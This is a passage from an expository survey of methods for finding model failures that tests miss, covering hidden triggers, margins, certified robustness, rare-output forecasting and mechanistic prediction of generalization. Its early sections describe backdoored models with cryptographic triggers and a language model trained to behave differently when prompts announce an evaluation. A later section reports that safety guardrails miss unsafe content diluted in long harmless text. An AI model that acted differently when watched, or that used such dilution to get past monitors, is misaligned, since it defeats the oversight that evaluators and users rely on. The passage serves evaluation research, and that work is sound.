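With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/2 and L = 1, the formula gives 0.11 after 1,000 tests, a large error for a quantity between 0 and 1. After 50,000 tests, it gives less than 0.001, because the tests would almost certainly have hit a trigger. The formula therefore describes a danger of running too few tests on the wrong distribution, and running more tests reduces it.

A tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers faces a much weaker limit, (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.00002 for the same ε, L and 1,000 tests. Srivastava's proof places the triggers at random so that choosing inputs cleverly does not find them faster. But triggers placed this way are, on average, just as rare in real use, so they do little harm.

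Srivastava needs cryptography to get a large gap against such a tester. The construction uses a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. An input is a trigger if its first half equals the function applied to its second half. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use has the key and can produce a trigger every time. The tester has no key and can't compute the function in either direction. If the tester could compute it in the easy direction, it could make a trigger by picking any second half and calculating the first. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and Srivastava states that the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers.

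Srivastava also argues that looking inside the model avoids the problem. The proof assumes that the tester has a sample of inputs from real use and a probe that detects triggers with known accuracy. But a tester who can grade the model's outputs on that sample hardly needs the probe, which helps mainly when nobody can grade the outputs. By the inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 graded outputs are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The guarantee for a fairly good probe (80% of the way from guessing to perfect) requires about 62,000 samples.

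Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a simpler result from three assumptions:

1. The tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The model's behaviour may depend on cues that reveal whether it is in a test.
3. Among the possible models are two that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

So no test confined to those situations can tell the two models apart. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which would hold for almost any finite test, including a test of a calculator. The theorem doesn't show how likely real training is to produce the badly behaved model.

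Santos-Grueiro simulated two programs that have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One was written to take a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails marking the safe path were missing. The test layouts always had guardrails, and both programs failed in fewer than 0.01% of attempts. When the guardrails were missing half the time, the program with the shortcut failed in 48% of attempts and the other in 0.02%. A test without guardrails would have exposed the shortcut immediately.

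A second demonstration used a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained to output one label when the prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced real use. It did this perfectly with the original announcements. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. A model can learn to disguise its behavior in this way, but slightly varying the wording of the tests would have revealed that something was wrong.

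Santos-Grueiro rejects the conclusion that behavioural evaluation is uninformative. One wrong answer refutes a claim that a model is always right. The same paper proves that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use only to the extent that the information it receives differs. If testers draw unaltered inputs at random from real use, a trigger common in use will also be common in the tests. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the error rate, whatever the mechanism, as long as the use stays the same. After N tests, testers can estimate the rate of failures much rarer than one in N only by extrapolating, for example from how narrowly the correct answers outscored the alternatives.

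## Measuring how narrowly answers win

A test that counts wrong answers treats all correct answers alike, although some come much closer to being wrong than others. Two networks that add by angles, one with a single frequency and one with five, can both be right on every input while their margins differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Testers can measure how close an answer came to changing with three distances:

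- The margin is the correct answer's lead in logits. A tester with access to the logits can calculate it after a single run of the model.
- The input distance is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because a smaller change might also have worked. A proof can give a lower limit.
- The internal distance is how far an internal quantity is from its threshold. A carry potential of 0.98, for example, is 0.02 from the threshold at 1. The tester has to know which quantity matters, and can then read it with a probe or push it until the output changes.

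These distances can differ. Suppose a model rounds the carry potential sharply in a middle layer. Potentials of 0.98 and 0.50 both become a carry of 0, and the resulting digits can have equally large margins. The margin then measures how much error the later layers could add without changing the digit, but not how close the carry came to being wrong.

### From the margin to a guaranteed distance

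A Lipschitz constant links the margin to the input distance. It limits how much a function can enlarge a change. If the difference between the correct answer's logit and any rival's has Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by a distance d changes that difference by at most L × d. The answer can't change until the margin reaches zero, so

input distance ≥ margin / L

With a margin of 1.2 and L = 4, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls such a guaranteed distance a certificate. The certificate is exact for the imaginary picture classifier that adds up weighted pixels, because the worst change lowers the margin by as much as the bound allows.

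For a real network, L is usually unknown. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast for every network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe value, but it is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a change, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row would give a product of over a million, and the resulting certificate would be too small to be useful.

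Engineers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most earlier ones had 32 million parameters or fewer. The larger networks raised by up to 8% the share of pictures that were both classified correctly and certified to a distance of 1. That distance is still small, since a change of length 1 spread evenly over a picture with 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1 alters each value by less than 0.003.

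The method doesn't carry over easily to language models. Hu and colleagues avoided attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Text also has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, since replacing one token with another is always a discrete change.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without a known Lipschitz constant for the original network. A program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common answer. Suppose a share p₁ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer and a share p₂ gets the runner-up. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the result of the vote can't change within a distance of

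R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With two possible answers, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p₁). At σ = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.64 when p₁ is 90% and 1.16 when p₁ is 99%.

The program has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of copies, so large certificates require many copies. If 200 copies all get the same answer, the lower bound on p₁ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.966, so the program can't certify more than about 1.8σ. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the limit rises to 3.8σ. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours of GPU time.

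Accuracy also falls quickly as the certified distance grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The best earlier method in its comparison certified correct answers for 69.8% of pictures when the changes to all pixels added up to at most 0.5, but for only 29.2% when they could add up to 3. The networks were trained on noisy pictures. With ordinary training, the figure was about 10%, no better than guessing.

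An answer with a low certificate may still be robust. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing with 200 copies to a language model that detects attacks on computer networks. The detector's measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points above its certified accuracy. Part of that gap may be because the two figures used different measures of distance and the measured robustness excluded inputs that the detector had already got wrong.

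### Guardrails on long texts

Margins can also show why a model fails as conditions change. Guardrails are classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them on safe and unsafe samples surrounded by harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the guardrails' average detection rate for unsafe samples fell from 76% to 25%. The share of safe samples they recognised hardly changed.

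In six guardrails, the researchers recorded the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", which is the margin when the sample is unsafe. The average margin shrank in all six between the shortest and longest texts, and in several guardrails some margins fell below zero, where the answer becomes "safe". The attention weight on the unsafe sample fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value.

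Attention, margins and detection could all have fallen with length for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the shared trend with length, across 48 combinations of guardrail and length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and detection rate, and 0.56 between attention and detection rate. The correlation between margin and detection rate is unsurprising, since a guardrail normally detects an unsafe sample exactly when the margin is positive. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative about the mechanism, but it may partly reflect fixed differences between the six guardrails, which the calculation does not remove.

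When the researchers filled the long texts with copies of the unsafe sample instead of harmless text, the margins no longer shrank systematically, which is better evidence that dilution shrinks them. Detection still fell by 17.9 percentage points, so length also hurts detection in other ways. Some failures don't show up in the margin between two labels. At 32,000 words of mostly harmless text, four guardrails gave no valid label in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases.

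In another experiment, the researchers hid the harmless text from the six guardrails, which raised detection on long inputs from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the unsafe sample and showed an equal amount of harmless text, the guardrails still answered "unsafe" 24% of the time, so some of the original detections may have been correct by coincidence.

Checking long texts in chunks of 256 words raised a combined score for missed samples and false alarms from 40 to 78 out of 100 on the longest texts. But a version that adapted the chunk size to text length also increased false alarms on safe samples from 17% to 29% across all lengths.

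### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

Compression makes a language model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits or removing some of its parts. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that storing the weights with fewer digits changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For example, if 78 right answers became wrong and 58 wrong ones became right on a test of 1,000 questions, 136 answers would have switched but accuracy would have fallen by only 2 points.

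Surprisingly, the switches between right and wrong answers nearly cancel. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only one time in three. The balance would make sense if the model's wrong answers tend to win narrowly, with the right answer often second, because a small disturbance would then correct many of them.

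Even an uncompressed model can change its answers, because computers round after every addition, so the sum depends on the order of the numbers. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server that handles several users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. Identical prompts can then produce slightly different logits.

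The highest logit usually stays the highest when the computation is approximate. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the next token changes only when two candidates are almost tied, but all the text after it can then change too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's models with fixed random seeds, in which differences were rare and concentrated at a few positions.

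These rare near ties can noticeably affect a test score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran the same models with different batch sizes and hardware. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the score of one model trained to write long solutions had a standard deviation of up to 8.4 percentage points, or about two and a half questions. For two models that give shorter answers, the standard deviation was at most 1.9 points. Long solutions contain more tokens, so there are more chances for a near tie.

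Running a prompt on several set-ups is therefore an easy way to find the narrowest wins. But an unchanged answer shows only that the margin was larger than a tiny rounding error.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Margins might also help estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Wu and Hilton tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random inputs of a given type make a model output a particular unlikely token. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight types. They then chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

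The simplest method fits a bell curve to the difference between the target token's logit and the highest logit, and uses the curve to estimate how often that difference exceeds zero. If the average difference is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations away and the estimate is about 3 in 10 million. A standard deviation of 2.2 makes the estimate nearly ten times as high. The bell curve may also have the wrong shape far from its centre, where the estimate is made. In the tests, this method did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

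A better method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's last internal state into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second from another. About 65,000 real states yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling did best. It picks inputs that make the target token more likely, then corrects for that selection. If the selection makes a one-in-a-million input appear one time in ten, each appearance counts as only 1/100,000. The method relies on finding such inputs, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be irreversible. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random would still give a good estimate of that code's probability.

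This ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition method tended to overestimate.

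Their own method uses the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, which is negative until the target scores highest. It keeps the internal states with the highest leads, generates variations of them and repeats the selection until the lead reaches zero. If each of six rounds keeps a tenth of the states, the estimated probability is one in a million. This method was more accurate overall when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The decomposition method did better when underestimates counted more, because its errors tended to be overestimates.

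All these methods estimate how often a single token scores highest, an event much simpler than most failures that developers worry about. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, beat random sampling without running any inputs, but only for untrained networks.

### Forecasting the worst case

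When a product draws tokens at random, an answer with a large margin still sometimes loses. A single rival that trails by 7 appears about once in 1,100 draws. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

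Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger set of requests. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, then convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least that high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer requests.

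Suppose the highest probability among 100 requests is e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, and among 1,000 requests it is e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability will be about 2% among 10,000 requests and 14% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

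The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The larger set also always came from the same source as the smaller one, so the test doesn't show what happens when users start asking different questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

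Some of the error is chance, and some arises because the highest scores don't follow a straight line. The forecast can also be too low because the small set contains no example of a rare but risky kind of prompt. Fitting a better curve can't fix this if the observed scores carry no information about that kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so testers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

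Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking paraphrases of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for other wordings.

### When a large margin misleads

The margin measures the correct answer's lead, so a tester must know the correct answer to calculate it. Otherwise, the tester can only measure the lead of whatever answer the model chose, and that answer may be wrong even when its lead is large. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 99% shortly before it lost its ring of stones. Brau and colleagues likewise note that certificates guarantee that an answer is stable but not that it is right.

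A shortcut can also produce a correct answer with a large margin. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag may have had large margins on every test picture with the tag, so measuring them would not have revealed the shortcut. Margins measured on familiar inputs also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, as happened when the guardrails were given long texts instead of short ones.

The size of a margin means little on its own. Multiplying all logits by ten makes every margin and the Lipschitz constant L ten times as large, but it doesn't change which token has the highest logit or the ratio margin / L. *LiST* makes the equivalent point about dividing logits by a temperature, a common adjustment. A margin of 3 in one model may therefore be safer than a margin of 8 in another. Comparisons within one model are more useful, although the same margin can still tolerate a larger disturbance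 on one input than on another.

### Finding where margins run out

These studies suggest a procedure for finding failures that an ordinary test would miss. It is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Choose something that could make the task harder, such as the length of the input, the number of borderline carries or the amount of irrelevant text.
2. At each level of difficulty, run about 1,000 inputs with known answers. Record the margin at the token that decides the answer, and compare the correct token with all others, including invalid ones. In a long answer, use the lowest margin among the tokens that matter. A near tie between two ways of phrasing the same answer is harmless.
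3. Plot the lowest margins against difficulty, for example the value that 1% of the margins fall below.
4. Estimate where this line reaches zero, and test most heavily just before and beyond that point.
5. Look at what the inputs with the lowest margins have in common, and construct more of them.

The following invented results show why the average is the wrong thing to plot:

| Input length | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
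|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Margin that 1% of answers fall below | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

At least 99% of answers are correct at every length. If both trends continue, the average margin reaches zero at length 160, but the lowest 1% of margins start to become negative before length 42. A tester who watched only the average or the accuracy would have little reason to check lengths near 42.

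The straight line only indicates where to test, since margins may fall faster or level off. The new tests also check the method. If most errors occur on inputs similar to those with low margins, the low margins pointed to a real weakness. If errors occur where similar inputs had large margins, the model is probably following a wrong rule, and the tester has to examine the mechanism to find out which.

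## Predicting failures from the mechanism

Examining a mechanism is most useful if what a tester finds on familiar inputs also holds on unfamiliar ones. The tester may want to predict whether a particular answer is right, or which rule a model will follow when several fit its training data equally well.

### Checking for the usual mechanism

If a model solved familiar problems by a certain method, it will probably be right on a new problem where it still uses that method, and less reliable where it doesn't. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, turned this idea into a test. In one of their tasks, the model has to decide whether a price lies in a range, for example whether an item at $7.50 costs between $5 and $10. The test has three steps:

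1. Propose a simple causal model of the task. Here it has two internal variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.
2. Find these variables in the network by swapping activations between questions. Suppose one question has a price that is too low, so the answer is "no". If the researchers copy in the lower-limit check from a question with a price in range, the answer should change to "yes".
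3. Run the model on a new question, copy its checks into familiar questions, and see whether the answers change as the causal model predicts.

For the second step, a training procedure searched Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations for the directions along which swaps most often gave the predicted answer. It used only questions the model had answered correctly. It found both checks at the token for the item's price, the lower-limit check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-limit check in layers 11 and 12.

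Suppose a new question uses a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, and the model answers "yes". If it used the usual method, both checks must be true. Copying the lower-limit check from the lira question into a dollar question whose price is too low should change that answer to "yes", and so should copying the upper-limit check into one whose price is too high. The researchers repeat this with many dollar questions. The share of copies that have the predicted effect is the new answer's score, and a low score predicts a wrong answer. They call the method counterfactual simulation.

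The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to the new question. But in the price task, the expected values of the checks come from the model's answer, so the score measures only whether the checks control the answer in the usual way. If the model classified $7.50 as above a limit of $8 and stored that result in the usual form, the swaps would work and the method would still predict a correct answer.

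Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute. A probe learns from familiar questions to read the value of each variable, and its confidence on a new question is the score. Low confidence can mean that the internal value is close to a threshold or unlike anything in the familiar questions.

### Results on changed inputs

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks: the price ranges, naming the person mentioned only once in a sentence, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. They changed each task in two ways that should not matter to a model with a sound method, such as adding typos or replacing English names with Chinese ones. These changes usually lowered the model's accuracy.

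They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. Confidence scores use the probability the model gives its own output. Ordinary probes learn from examples of right and wrong answers to predict whether an answer is right, using activations that may or may not affect the output.

The measure of success, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows a probe on the last token of the prompt and the confidence score with the best average on changed inputs. The figures for changed inputs are averages over the two changes.

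| Task | Familiar: confidence | Familiar: probe | Familiar: simulation | Changed: confidence | Changed: probe | Changed: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Name mentioned once | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| City's country | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
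| Harry Potter | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On familiar inputs, the probe averaged 0.88, nearly as good as counterfactual simulation at 0.90. On changed inputs, the probe fell to 0.71, while the simulation fell only to 0.86. Many activations are correlated with correct answers on familiar inputs, but the correlation often disappears on changed inputs if the model doesn't use those activations to produce the answer.

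Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods on changed inputs. This figure matches the gap, in percentage points, between the simulation and the confidence score, which averaged 0.72 in the table. A tester who knew the best baseline for each change in advance would have averaged 0.80, and the simulation's gain over that is about 6 points. Value probing averaged 0.75.

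The clearest contrast came from changing the city task so that the prompt contained two solved examples from a single country. The model got 89% of the questions right with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The AUC-ROC of the confidence score fell from 0.90 with the Vietnam examples to 0.69 with the Suriname examples, while that of the simulation stayed at 0.93.

The method did worst on multiple-choice questions, where the causal model covered only how the model selects an option. A check based on that causal model can detect when the model picks an option in an unusual way, but not when it makes an algebra mistake.

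### Predicting which rule a network learned

The price task has a known method, and the tester only has to check whether the model still uses it. A harder case is a network whose training data fit two rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string the networks had to accept, such as "(())()", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every string they had to reject had unequal numbers. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking their nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training.

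The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. The counting rule accepts all of these strings, and the nesting rule rejects them all. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90%, including only three that rejected them all. The rest rejected some strings, but fewer than 90%. Nearly all the networks that accepted every string had one layer, while the 28 had two or three.

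Twelve of the one-layer networks instead accepted a string if it started with an opening bracket, although this rule would have failed on half of the strings they had to reject in training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The rule appeared only in networks trained without the setting that discourages large weights.

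The researchers looked at attention to predict the rule from familiar strings alone. The depth at each point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "())(", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the −1 shows that the string is not nested. In some heads, the attention weights from the end of the string clearly separated positions with negative depth from the others.

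Networks that had at least one such head when tested on familiar strings were much more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new ones. The number of layers and the training settings also affected whether networks followed the rule, but knowing about the heads improved the prediction. In every group of two- or three-layer networks where those factors did not determine the outcome, the median network without such a head followed the rule no more often than the 25th-percentile network with one.

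But some of these heads did not implement the rule. Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal weights and retested the networks. Networks whose heads picked out negative depths on the new strings got worse at rejecting them, as one would expect. Other networks had heads that attended to positions where the depth had the same sign as at the end of the string, and these networks got better. The presence of this second type of head indicated that a network followed the nesting rule, but the heads themselves interfered with it.

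The intervention removed all heads at once, so it could have disturbed other useful parts. Removing one head at a time gave smaller effects in the same directions.

A quarter of the heads that matched the sign at the end of familiar strings switched to detecting negative depth on the new strings. A correct description of a head on familiar data could therefore be wrong on new data, as can happen with simplified models of whole networks. Interventions on familiar strings also poorly predicted the effects on new ones. Removing the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 percentage points on average, and the size of this effect was only weakly correlated with the effect on the new strings (0.24).

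Huang and colleagues found that the activations a model uses are the best predictors, while Li and colleagues found useful predictors among parts that worked against the predicted rule. These results are compatible because the first concerns single answers from one model and the second concerns differences between many networks. But developers can trust an indicator that isn't a cause only after comparing many networks, and they can't train hundreds of copies of a large model to do that.

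### Comparing circuits across versions of a task

Another approach doesn't require a theory of how the model solves the task. If a model uses the same circuit for short and long sums, it may have a general method, whereas different circuits suggest separate methods that could fail outside their range. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures this by removing each connection between a model's parts and recording how much its performance changes. This gives a ranking of connections by importance for each subtask, such as adding a three-digit and a six-digit number. For a given division of a task into subtasks,

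circuit stability = average of ρ(c_s, c_t) over pairs of subtasks s and t

Here c_s lists the importance of every connection for subtask s, and ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical.

Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 64 addition subtasks with one to eight digits in each number. The circuits formed about five groups. For example, the model used different circuits when the first number was much longer than when the second was, although the order doesn't change the sum. Its accuracy also depended on the order, at 63% when a six-digit number came before a three-digit one and 41% when the three-digit number came first. The circuits for numbers of equal length formed their own group. The model got 67% of sums right when both numbers had six digits, but only 22% when the second had seven.

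Whether high stability is desirable depends on the expression. Adding brackets to a logical expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change its value, so a model should handle both forms the same way. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used different circuits for them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added brackets. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the value, so different circuits are appropriate.

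Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks, so these results explain failures that a behavioural evaluation would also have revealed. They don't show that someone could use the circuit for short sums to predict accuracy on long sums before testing the long ones.

Predicting individual answers is a stricter test. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each model, they identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to its answers in digits. They then measured how much these neurons contributed to the model's answer to each problem written in words.

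The answer was almost always wrong when the contribution was low, and more likely, but not certain, to be right when it was high. The method therefore predicts failure better than success, which makes sense if a model can use its adding circuit properly and still misread a number word or write the result incorrectly.

The method needs only a format in which the model is known to be accurate, not a set of correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted correctness at least as well as probes trained on thousands of labelled problems written in digits. But a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token did slightly better in English and much better in Spanish and Italian. Circuit use still added some information in all three languages.

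In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, were consistent across examples but largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. Sun's method treats much of each layer as one component, so part of the stability it measures may come from components that matter for almost every task.

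A circuit averaged over many examples can also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed tasks that a model handled in different ways, and the usual methods found a single circuit that scored about as well as the separate circuits. They also found evidence of different mechanisms within individual tasks. The model's computation on a new input might therefore differ from the average circuit and still use a mechanism that works.

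### Finding flaws by reading the weights

All these methods run the model on some inputs. In principle, a tester could also predict failures from the weights alone, since they determine every output. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tried this on networks in which they had planted flaws. The networks screened requests for radiotherapy plans using eight numbers, such as the requested dose and the volume of the jaw inside the target area. Four written rules determined which requests had to go to a physicist instead of straight to automated planning.

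The researchers planted three kinds of flaw through the training data:

- Hidden rules: every training request that broke one rule also broke another, so the network could ignore the first rule and still be right. Four conditions hid a different rule each.
- A shifted threshold: the network reacted to an unachievable dose limit for the spinal cord only when the limit was more than 3 gray too low.
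- Hidden triggers: the network approved requests with missing information if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

They trained three networks for each of these six conditions. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, then received the rules and the weights of one network at a time, with no test requests and no way to run code. It correctly described the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks: all 12 with a hidden rule, all three with a shifted threshold, and one of the three with a trigger. It also repaired all 16 by editing the weights, usually changing three of the 433.

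The shifted threshold, for example, can be predicted from a network's weights and constants without running a request. If a unit responds to the amount by which the cord limit is too low, its input is that amount divided by 10, times a weight w, plus a constant b. The unit switches on when this input exceeds zero, which happens once the amount passes −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.52, that is 2.6 gray. In the three flawed networks, the earliest such unit switched on between 2.5 and 2.7 gray, so these networks would miss smaller violations. In the others, it switched on almost immediately.

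Simple calculations, each chosen for one type of flaw, found the same 15 hidden rules and shifted thresholds. For example, a network that ignores a rule has weak weights on that rule's inputs. The language model had the advantage of finding the flaws without being told what to look for. But all 15 flaws were visible in single units, so its success doesn't show that it could find a flaw spread across many units.

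It was much less reliable on networks without planted flaws. Of five healthy networks, it correctly judged two to be healthy on its own and a third only when the researchers forced it to answer. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth, where its attempted repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong, and never reached a conclusion on the fifth. In four preliminary networks, it found the planted flaw but missed an accidental one that sent about a quarter of requests with missing information straight to planning.

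The missed triggers also weaken Srivastava's argument that looking inside a model avoids the problem of hidden triggers. Nusrat and Nusrat cite earlier work showing that triggers can be built so that no efficient inspection of the weights reveals them.

Ordinary testing was better at finding the flaws than reading the weights. The researchers could write the four rules as code. Comparing all the networks with this code on about 400,000 requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. With at most 150 test requests and without access to the weights, the language model found the hidden rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes per network. Reading the weights was mainly useful for locating a flaw and repairing it without changing the rest of the network.

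Even a repair that passed hundreds of thousands of tests could be fragile. Some edits used weights of 100,000 or more, and all of these failed when the researchers ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, which can't represent such large numbers. In most of these cases, the score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that should have gone to a physicist.

The results did not get worse with network size within the range tested. The language model found and repaired a hidden jaw rule in two networks with 1,377 parameters and two with 4,801, and took less time than on the smallest networks. But the same simple calculation also found these flaws, and the researchers didn't test the other flaws at these sizes. In an earlier experiment by Takehi and colleagues, a language model could not tell from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter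 model had been trained to agree with its user.

### What the methods need

The methods that come closest to explaining a failure also require the most prior knowledge. They all need access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial models.

| Method | What else the tester needs | Largest model on which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | A causal model of the task and familiar inputs that the model got right | 8 billion parameters on changed inputs, 13 billion on familiar ones |
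| Value probing | The same, but only one run per new input | 8 billion |
| Attention patterns | Many similar networks and their results on the deciding inputs | Three layers |
| Circuit stability | A division of the task into subtasks, with correct answers | 9 billion |
| Use of the circuit for digits | A format in which the model is accurate | 32 billion |
| Reading the weights | Written rules, but no inputs | 4,801 |

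The consistency check on carries also belongs here, since it uses a known rule and trained probes, and it worked on a model with 8 billion parameters. Some methods are harder to use on large models because of the computation they take. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because the method needs many runs for every answer.

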